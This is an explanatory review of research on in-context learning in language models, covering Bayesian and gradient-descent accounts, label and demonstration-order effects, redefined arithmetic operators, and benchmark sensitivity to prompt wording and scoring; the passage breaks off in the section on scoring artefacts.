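One account treats in-context learning as recognition. The model met many tasks in training, such as translating into French or judging film reviews, and the demonstrations indicate which one the prompt calls for. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) expressed this as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. In symbols, for a query $x$ and demonstrations $D = (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$:

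$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t P(y \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid x, D), \qquad P(t \mid x, D) \propto P(t \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_i, y_i \mid t)$$

The model averages the answers given by each known task $t$, weighted by the task's probability. This probability starts from a prior that reflects training and the query. Each demonstration then multiplies it by how well the task fits that demonstration.

On this account, in-context learning should be unreliable when the demonstrations fit several tasks. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give the example "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". Both demonstrations fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York, and replacing one demonstration can change it. With "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul", only "name the largest city" fits. Tong and colleagues proved that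 the error on an unseen prompt is at most roughly $\kappa^{L^2}$ times the worst error on prompts from training. Here $\kappa > 1$ grows with the distance from the training prompts, and $L$ measures how sharply the error can change as the prompt changes. Ambiguous demonstrations make $L$ large. The bound covers the worst case, so it doesn't determine whether a particular prompt will fail.

The Bayesian account also predicts that a model will discount demonstrations that contradict a strong prior, and will treat an unfamiliar task as the nearest familiar one. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, concluded from a related theory that in-context learning mostly identifies tasks and involves little learning. It may also draw on memorised text. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that demonstrations bring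 out memorised training data, most effectively when the inputs are given without labels.

The rival account is that the network runs a learning algorithm on its context. The usual candidate is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in small steps to reduce errors during training. The simplest case is a prompt of numerical examples to which the network has to fit a line, $y = w \cdot x$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives

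$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad \hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The prediction is a sum of the demonstrated answers, each weighted by how closely its input resembles the query. An attention head also computes a weighted sum over earlier positions, so a simplified attention layer can compute this prediction without changing any of the model's parameters.

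If models learn from their demonstrations as ordinary learners do, they should fail when the demonstrations are few or noisy, or when the query is far from them. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, found that transformers trained on linear regression came close to ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. The transformers handled mild changes in the data but got worse under severe ones. Least squares would have handled many of those severe changes, and *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* disputes that the network implements it at all. Evidence from language also weighs against this view. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on simple artificial languages drawn at random, so that training could not help. The models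 did consistently worse than n-gram models, which predict the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens earlier in the text.

On a mixed account, models do both. They quickly pick a known task, then slowly adjust it to fit the demonstrations. The balance may depend on the training data. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that heavy-tailed training distributions, in which extreme cases are relatively common, made the choice of task more robust when conditions changed but worsened generalisation, especially with little data. Niu, Dutta and colleagues, in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, describe the mechanism as still controversial, with some researchers attributing in-context learning entirely to memorised data and others to a genuine algorithm.

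### Random and flipped labels

In the best-known label experiment, Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in the demonstrations with labels picked at random from the same set, so a positive review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell across twelve models, including GPT-3. This supports the view that models use demonstrations to recognise a task rather than learn it, because random labels contain nothing to learn, but the reviews, label words and layout still identify the task.

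*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that an experiment with random labels still counts the true answer as correct, while one with flipped labels counts the reversed answer as correct. A model can therefore pass the random-label test while ignoring the labels, but it must follow them to pass the flipped-label test. Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that small models largely kept to the ordinary meanings of the labels, whereas large ones could override those meanings and follow the demonstrations.

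More recent results on small models are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed labels on 51.6% of film reviews from IMDB and 52.6% from SST-2, about what they would get by guessing between the two labels. The demonstrations had disrupted the ordinary task without teaching the reversed one. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that all its models, including some with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion weights, could learn flipped labels on tasks about understanding a supplied text. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model follows flipped labels. The requested behaviour also matters, since *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that reversing sentiment labels took many more demonstrations than getting a model to adopt a persona.

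### When every demonstration has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that labels can strongly affect a model's answer when they are all the same, an exception to the random-label result. The main task was to label descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". Six base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, were given eight demonstrations and then a description of a dog. With a balanced mix of labels, they ranked "dog" above "cat" in 51% to 86% of cases. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", that fell to between 0% and 12%. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, still got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none with eight "cat" labels.

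A Bayesian model should behave somewhat like this, because eight identical labels are good evidence that the task is to answer "cat" every time. Liu therefore ran a version with nonsense labels drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should have treated the varied nonsense as uninformative and gone back to the meaning of the description. But "answer with one of these odd words" is also a possible task, and it fits the demonstrations far better than naming animals does. The result is evidence against versions of the theory in which every known task has sensible labels, and weaker evidence against the general idea.

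Liu learned more by looking inside the network with a logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the final one. In Llama-3.2-1B, layers 9 to 11 favoured the correct animal almost every time, even when every demonstration had the same label. By layer 14 the correct answer had fallen to 0%, compared with 49% for balanced demonstrations. The network evidently had enough information to answer correctly before later layers replaced the answer with the demonstrated label. A logit lens can mislead because intermediate layers aren't trained to produce output, so Liu also transplanted attention outputs from a balanced run into Pythia-1B. Transplants in three layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced run's 0.443.

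These were small models, tested without the formatting that chat products use. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model, the standard chat format cut the accuracy gap to 18 percentage points, though the benefit varied between model families. A developer whose ten demonstrations are all approved loan applications should still check whether the model can return "rejected".

### Two sums that redefine the minus sign

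Very little evidence can override some of the most familiar knowledge a model has. Chang (2025), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, gave models this prompt:

```
7 - 4 = 11
5 - 2 = 7
8 - 3 = ?
```

Without the two sums, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 5. With them, all four answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo still answered 5 with the sums. It answered 11 when an unfamiliar symbol replaced the minus sign, so it could infer addition from two examples when the symbol had no established meaning. *Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory* (Chang, Kaya and Chang, 2025) reports the same change for GPT-4o, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek. All of these models are now much less capable than the best current ones.

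Chang also varied the number of demonstrations in a set of problems with redefined operators. The figures are the percentage of answers that followed the new definition:

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 12 | 45 | 48 | 52 |
| Two | 35 | 92 | 90 | 95 |
| Four | 72 | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| Eight | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

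Bayes' rule explains how a strong belief can give way so fast. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that the minus sign means subtraction, and that "7 − 4 = 11" is 900 times more likely if the sign means addition than if someone made a mistake. One such demonstration cuts the odds to about 11 to 1 for subtraction, and a second shifts them to 81 to 1 for addition. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that each demonstration multiplies the odds, so a belief that still looks secure after one demonstration can be overturned by the next.

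Chang and colleagues proposed a more specific formula, in which the "anchoring strength" of the demonstrations decides whether the new meaning wins:

$$S = \rho_d - d_r - \log k$$

Here $\rho_d$ is meant to measure how densely the model's training covered the target pattern, $d_r$ how far that pattern is from the model's default, and $k$ the number of demonstrations. The test used Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model, on addition in base 10, base 8 and base 9. Reaching 50% accuracy took an estimated 0.28, 1.83 and 2.91 demonstrations respectively, so rarer number systems did need more.

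The formula has weak support. The arithmetic experiment adds $\log k$ where the theory subtracts it. The measured densities for bases 8 and 9 are almost identical (9.67 and 9.62), so they don't explain why base 9 needed more than one extra demonstration. The paper also defines $d_r$ as one minus a cosine, which can't exceed 2, but reports values from 12 to 15. The observation that familiar patterns need fewer demonstrations is plausible without the formula.

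Models can infer different rules from the same ambiguous examples. After "33 − 27 = 60" and "11 − 9 = 20", the answer to "15 − 8" could be 23, by addition, or 70, by subtracting and multiplying by ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave 23, while GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 70. In the companion paper, Claude 4 gave 70 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 23, the reverse of the earlier Claude and Gemini results. A developer who upgrades the model without changing the prompt may therefore get answers that follow a different rule.

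Whether the flip counts as a failure depends on what the user intended. Someone introducing new notation wants 11, but someone whose spreadsheet contains two mistaken rows does not. Models can also make the opposite mistake. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) tested three frontier models on 30 logic and digital circuit problems whose prompts explicitly redefined an operator or component, and the models persistently reverted to the standard meanings. Those problems needed several steps of reasoning under the new definition, which may be harder than completing one sum.

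Later text can also undo a redefinition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), telling a model that a word had a new meaning strongly changed its predictions in the expected direction. One sentence placed after the redefinition could preserve, weaken or reverse this effect, although the same sentence did little on its own.

### Frequencies that demonstrations do not teach

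Following a new rule is different from reproducing how often things occur. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, asked Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to generate artificial records resembling those in real tables of credit card transactions, census records and bank marketing contacts. Companies generate such records when they can't share the original data. The models received a description of the table and between 0 and 100 real records, then generated 10,000 new ones.

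The researchers compared real and generated frequencies by total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

where $P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the shares of value $v$ in the real and generated tables. It is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 if the tables have no values in common. If a column is half "yes" and half "no" but the model generates 80% "yes", the distance is 0.3.

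Numerical columns such as age improved quickly. For Qwen, ten records cut their average distance from between 0.44 and 0.55 to about 0.2. Columns of categories, such as occupation, improved more slowly:

| Average distance for categories, Qwen2.5-7B | No records | 10 records | 100 records | Fine-tuned on 10% of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.378 | 0.065 |
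| Census | 0.522 | 0.319 | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Bank marketing | 0.353 | 0.261 | 0.147 | 0.032 |

Most of the remaining error came from the eight columns with 12 or more possible values. In both models, all eight were still at least 0.21 from the real frequencies after 100 records. The worst was a column of 494 occupations, at 0.83 for Qwen and 0.90 for Mistral. In the credit card table, 0.58% of transactions are fraudulent, so a faithful sample of 10,000 would contain about 58 frauds. The prompt stated that rate, but no sample contained any frauds, whatever the number of demonstrations, so a fraud detector trained on this data would have no examples of fraud to learn from.

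Pelusi and colleagues call this "categorical prior lock-in" because they think the output frequencies stay anchored to those in the training text. The name overstates the evidence, since demonstrations reduced the error in every table, and by more than half in two of them. The prompt gave summary statistics for numbers but not for most categories, which may explain some of the difference. A sample of 100 real records is also an imperfect guide. The researchers calculated that copying its frequencies exactly would leave a distance of 0.12 to 0.14 on columns with 12 to 16 values. The models' distances on those columns were larger, at 0.21 to 0.58, so they did not fully use the information in the prompt.

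Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting for Qwen, but it used between 1,116 and 129,668 records, while the prompt held at most 100. The fine-tuned model also generated records that were closer to real ones on average, which could be a privacy concern, although two tests for detecting which records it had trained on found almost nothing.

### What happens with a hundred demonstrations

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran one of the largest experiments on whether models learn from demonstrations or rely on what they already know. The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. They did nine tasks on artificial data, such as deciding whether a binary string contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is another reversed, or whether a route through a maze is valid. Strings of arbitrary symbols gave the models little to remember from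 training. De Wynter gave them up to 100 demonstrations and collected 1.89 million predictions per model.

The study varied or removed one ingredient at a time:

- **Instructions.** Some prompts had a description of the task and some had only demonstrations. In "word salad" prompts, random words replaced the description.
- **Reasoning.** Chain-of-thought prompts asked for intermediate steps before the answer. In another version random words replaced those steps too.
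- **Demonstrations.** De Wynter shuffled them, drew new ones for each query, or used only demonstrations with a negative answer.
- **Test data.** The rules that generated the test inputs moved away from those behind the demonstrations in four increasing steps.

Accuracy generally rose with more demonstrations and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful in a typical prompt. The differences between models and between prompts also shrank. Accuracy with word-salad instructions started low, in some cases at zero, but eventually came close to accuracy with the real ones. One reason, according to the Bayesian formula, is that an instruction is a single piece of evidence, and its influence fades as demonstrations are added. Tong and colleagues proved a similar result, in which an upper bound on the instruction's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Their exception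 is a prompt that attaches different wrong instructions to different demonstrations.

More demonstrations did not make the models robust. Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations. It fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, although these gave the best results on four tasks. Scores also varied widely between similar tasks. Averaged over models, the best prompt reached 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 63% at checking a path through a maze, although a simple machine that reads its input once can solve either task. On reversed strings, the best average was 61%, compared with 72% for k-nearest neighbours, a decades-old method that copies the labels of the most similar examples.

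De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning but is not a robust form of it. The models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt instead of the relations that define the task. For example, a model shown 100 short mazes may learn what valid answers for short mazes tend to look like, which helps little with a long one. The models' falling accuracy on unfamiliar inputs supports this reading but does not show which regularities they used.

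In de Wynter's experiments, GPT-4o did as well or better on average when every demonstration had a negative answer, though its accuracy varied more. By contrast, the performance of Liu's small models collapsed when all the labels matched. GPT-4o is much larger and has had instruction training, and many of de Wynter's prompts described the task, so it had other evidence that a positive answer was possible. Nobody has yet varied these factors separately.

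The tests excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain brittle on unfamiliar inputs. The four models tested are also old, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what today's systems can do.

### Why a few demonstrations can make results worse

Accuracy sometimes falls after the first few demonstrations and recovers as more are added. Ziqian Lin and Kangwook Lee offered an explanation in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024). In their mathematical model, training leaves the network with clusters of related tasks. Demonstrations change the weight the network gives each cluster (task retrieval) and shift its estimate of the task within a cluster (task learning). Retrieval can select the wrong cluster after very few demonstrations, and the error then rises until there are enough demonstrations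 for learning to correct it.

A small calculation shows how retrieval alone can produce the dip. Suppose the prompt contains film reviews with reversed labels, and the model considers three tasks. After reading only the query, it gives 90% to a task unrelated to sentiment, 9.9% to ordinary sentiment and 0.1% to reversed sentiment. Reviews are ten times more common in the two sentiment tasks than in the unrelated one. Labels follow the relevant sentiment rule 80% of the time, and are a coin toss in the unrelated task. Bayes' rule then gives these chances of producing the reversed label:

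| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the reversed label | 47% | 41% | 35% | 44% | 63% | 75% |

The first two reviews make it obvious that the task involves sentiment, and the model favours ordinary sentiment because it was much more likely than reversed sentiment to begin with. By the fourth demonstration, enough labels have contradicted ordinary sentiment that the model favours the reversed task. The model recovers here because it already knows the reversed task. If no known task fits, it has to learn one from the demonstrations, which can take far more of them.

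Experiments on real data rarely isolate this mechanism. Liu reports 90% to 100% accuracy without demonstrations for several models, but with eight balanced demonstrations, Pythia-1B reached only 56% on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was even lower with sixteen, so any recovery would require more. In de Wynter's study, prompts with two demonstrations and no instructions did worst on five of the nine tasks, partly because the models answered in the wrong format. A drop after a few demonstrations can therefore mean that the model selected the wrong task, or only that it used the wrong answer format. Checking invalid answers separately helps distinguish the two.

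### Majority labels, recent labels and common words

Which demonstrations a developer chooses, and in what order, can matter as much as how many. Tony Zhao and colleagues measured this for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). With four demonstrations from the SST-2 film reviews, merely reordering them moved accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%, close to the best systems of the time. They traced much of the instability to three biases:

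- **Majority-label bias.** The model favours the label that appears most often in the demonstrations.
- **Recency bias.** It favours labels near the end of the prompt, so two final negatives push it towards "negative".
- **Common-token bias.** It favours words that were frequent in its training text, whatever the demonstrations contain.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by replacing the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for this input, although it supports neither label. For a real review, the model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each probability by its value for the empty input yields 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected answer is "negative". The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it assumes that the bias is the same for empty and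 real inputs. Liu found that calibration still left a gap of 40 points when every demonstration had the same label.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Yao Lu and colleagues found that the same demonstrations could give nearly the best known results in one order and random guesses in another, and that a good order for one model need not suit another. Their remedy favours orders that do not lead the model to make the same confident prediction every time, and it improved GPT models' accuracy by a relative 13% across eleven tasks.

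The simplest forms of the two main theories don't predict order effects. The Bayesian formula multiplies one term per demonstration and the gradient-descent formula adds one, and neither a product nor a sum depends on order. In a real transformer, however, each demonstration can influence only what follows it, so order can matter. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads mostly attend more to later demonstrations, which is one plausible source of recency bias.

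### Searching for a better order

Trying every order soon becomes impractical as the number of demonstrations grows. Four demonstrations have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and eight have 8! = 40,320. At one second per order, testing all the orders of eight demonstrations would take about 11 hours. Sixteen demonstrations have about 21 trillion orders, which would take more than 600,000 years. The search is even larger if the demonstrations must also be chosen, because there are about 7.5 quadrillion ways to pick eight from a pool of 100 and arrange them.

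Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, search by learning which orders tend to work. Their method gives each demonstration $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and builds an order one place at a time, choosing among the remaining demonstrations with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The probability of a complete order $\pi$ is

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{r=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{j \in R_r} e^{\theta_j}}$$

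where $\pi_r$ is the demonstration in place $r$ and $R_r$ is the set not yet placed before that choice. If three demonstrations A, B and C have values of $e^{\theta}$ equal to 4, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The reverse order has about 5%. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with equal scores, so that every order is equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of orders and measure the model's accuracy with each on labelled training questions.
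3. Keep the best fifth and adjust the scores to make orders like them more likely.
4. Repeat, then draw some final candidates and keep the one that does best on separate validation questions.

One set of scores can't represent a rule such as "B works well second, but only if A comes first". Batorski and Swoboda therefore also tried a mixture of four sets. They tested the method on five text classification tasks with two open-weight models, keeping the demonstrations the same for every ordering method. The table gives average accuracy, with the mixture version in the PLR rows:

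| Model and method | 4 demonstrations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original order | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of random orders | 73.6% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PLR | 74.1% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original order | 70.7% | 73.1% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best of random orders | 73.3% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PLR | 73.5% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 79.9% |

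With 32 demonstrations, PLR scored about 3 percentage points higher than the original order and 1 to 2 points higher than a random search that tried the same number of orders. Much of the gain therefore came from simply trying several orders. The gains also varied widely between tasks. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen's accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 76.6% to 85.2%, while its accuracy on one set of film reviews stayed close to 91.8%. With 32 demonstrations, Lu and colleagues' method, which averages the model's uncertainty over test inputs, improved Llama's average result by less than a point and did not improve Qwen's.

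PLR also works on tasks with free-form answers, where methods that compare label probabilities can't be used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four well-ordered demonstrations raised Qwen's accuracy from 35.5% to 40.9%.

These gains could be consistent with de Wynter's finding that shuffling made little difference once there were many demonstrations. De Wynter compared average accuracies, whereas an ordering method searches for the best order. Average accuracy can stay the same after a shuffle even if some orders are several points better than others. The tasks and models also differed, so neither study shows how much order matters for a current frontier model.

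The search needs labelled examples to score the orders, and a team that chose prompting because it had only a few examples may not have them. Batorski and Swoboda run the search separately for each task and have tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The search finds an order that works but doesn't show why it works, so a team that replaces a demonstration or changes the model can't assume the old order is still good.

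## How wording and format change the answer

The order of the demonstrations can change the answer when it shouldn't. So can the separator after a field name, a typo in the question, or the choice between two phrasings of the same request. Researchers agree that such meaning-preserving changes often alter the results, but disagree about why. Some attribute the differences to the models, others to the software that scores the answers.

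### Formatting in the Llama 2 era

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. For example, such a variation might change "Sentence: Beautiful film" to "SENTENCE - Beautiful film". The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Using larger models, more demonstrations or instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so a test that gives every model the same arbitrary format may favour one of them by chance.

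*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews similar results. In one, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart, and the worst scored only 9.38%. In another, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models scored highest. The gaps of 76 and 45 points compare the best prompt with the worst, so a typical edit changes the score much less. Llama 2 is also several generations old.

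### Four kinds of meaning-preserving change

A much broader test comes from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took eight published benchmarks, edited the questions and compared accuracy before and after. Six of the benchmarks are multiple choice: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The edits fall into four groups:

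- word-level changes, which add typos or extra spaces, delete common words such as "the", or merge and split words
- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- augmentation, which adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases by GPT-4o, which change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

The edits had to keep everything needed to reach the correct answer. A model judge checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest edits and found five that broke this rule, including one where an edit had broken up the words "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. But the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make.

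The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no demonstrations.

| Model | Unedited accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
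| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt all the models, commercial and open-weight, by a similar amount. Padding barely affected the commercial models but hurt some open-weight models a lot. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points, though that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.4). The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning, which is cheaper but doesn't show its best performance.

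Including demonstrations in the prompt did not reliably protect models from the effects of these edits. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points with demonstrations and 16.5 without, and typos lowered Qwen3 32B's by 18.3 points with demonstrations and 7.5 without. For Llama 3.3 70B, both losses were slightly smaller with demonstrations. Combining edits usually lowered scores further. Some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU score by about 45 points, and the order of the two edits could change the size of the drop.

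The commercial models were not tested on HumanEval and GSM8K, the two tests with open-ended answers. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, mostly because the model copied the damaged words into its program. One answer contained `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but can't run. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, with no similar visible cause. The same padding cut Llama 3.3 70B's score by only 4.5 points, and augmentation raised its score by 11.8 points.

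### How much the rankings move

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, and some adjacent models had similar scores to begin with. For example, the two 70-billion-weight Llama models were less than two points apart on average.

Spearman's rank correlation gives a better idea of the size of the changes. For $n$ models, where $d_k$ is the number of places that model $k$ moves,

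$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

An unchanged ranking scores 1. If two neighbours among six models swap places, $\rho = 1 - 12/210$, or 0.94. If one model drops three places and three others each move up one, the result is 0.66. Without demonstrations, extra spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, close to a single swap. Quotation marks gave 0.67 and line breaks 0.63, about the same as moving one model three places. A company choosing between models of similar quality could therefore pick a different one because of line breaks in its test prompts.

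### Reasoning and newer models

Romanou and colleagues also tested how typos, deleted words and extra spaces affect Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. These edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%), so reasoning reduced the loss by only 0.41 points. A model judge rated the reasoning slightly lower when the text had been edited, and answers were more often correct when the reasoning was rated higher.

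The main results show larger losses for the same model and edits, of 4.3 to 6.5 points. The reasoning analysis pooled all the questions instead of averaging the benchmarks, and it excluded questions where the software could not extract an answer. If typos often caused extraction to fail, excluding those questions would make the measured loss smaller.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a later model, GPT-5.4, on samples of 100 questions. Its standard mode had the highest accuracy on clean text, 90.8%, but was not as robust as that score would suggest. Its thinking mode was about as accurate on clean text but lost 14.7 points when the questions contained keyboard typos, the largest such loss among the frontier configurations tested. Accuracy fell most on school mathematics and least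 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

This result conflicts with the small benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, but the samples were small and the models, tasks and typos differed. Together, the two studies give no good reason to rely on reasoning as a defence against typos. They also suggest that typos still affect newer models.

### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

A model that scores 50% might get the same half of the questions right every time, or a different half with each wording. Romanou and colleagues distinguish these cases by splitting the variance of the results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

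$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

The item part measures how much questions differ in difficulty for that model, and the prompt part measures how much the result for one question varies with its wording. Brittleness is the prompt part as a share of the total.

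Suppose a model answers four questions, each in five versions, and gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 versions right:

| Question | Share correct, $p$ | Squared distance from the mean, $(p-0.5)^2$ | Variance within the question, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The item part is 0.17 and the prompt part is 0.08, so brittleness is 0.08/0.25, or 32%. Only questions 2 and 3 contribute to the prompt part, because wording made no difference to the other two.

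On the real benchmarks, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The prompt's share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, but question difficulty was the main source of variance on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

These shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording because the researchers ran each version only once. If the one failure on question 2 came from random variation between identical runs, the calculation would still count it as an effect of wording. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on multi-turn scientific tasks and averages three runs per condition. Measuring the variation, however, requires comparing the repeated runs with one another.

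A reliable model can also have a high brittleness score. If the model in the example had got 5, 5, 5 and 4 versions right, its accuracy would be 95%, but its brittleness would be 84%. Difficulty would hardly vary, so the single failure would account for most of the variance. Romanou and colleagues similarly explain the high shares on MMLU and GPQA as a sign that many models now know most of the material. The score also depends on which edits the test includes, and it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another.

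### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One rigid method searches the response for a fixed pattern and may reject a correct answer that uses a synonym. Another, log-likelihood scoring, picks the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability. If the model was about to write "The correct answer is B", the probability of "B" as the next token may be a poor guide to the answer it would have given.

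To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and the way they asked for a response. They scored the responses by the usual rigid methods where these existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a model judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

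The largest difference was for Google's Gemma-2 9B on ARC. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.005. Hua and colleagues give the judged range as 0.17, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, while a range of 0.017 would fit the reported 0.005.

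Rankings became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. For the last column, human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

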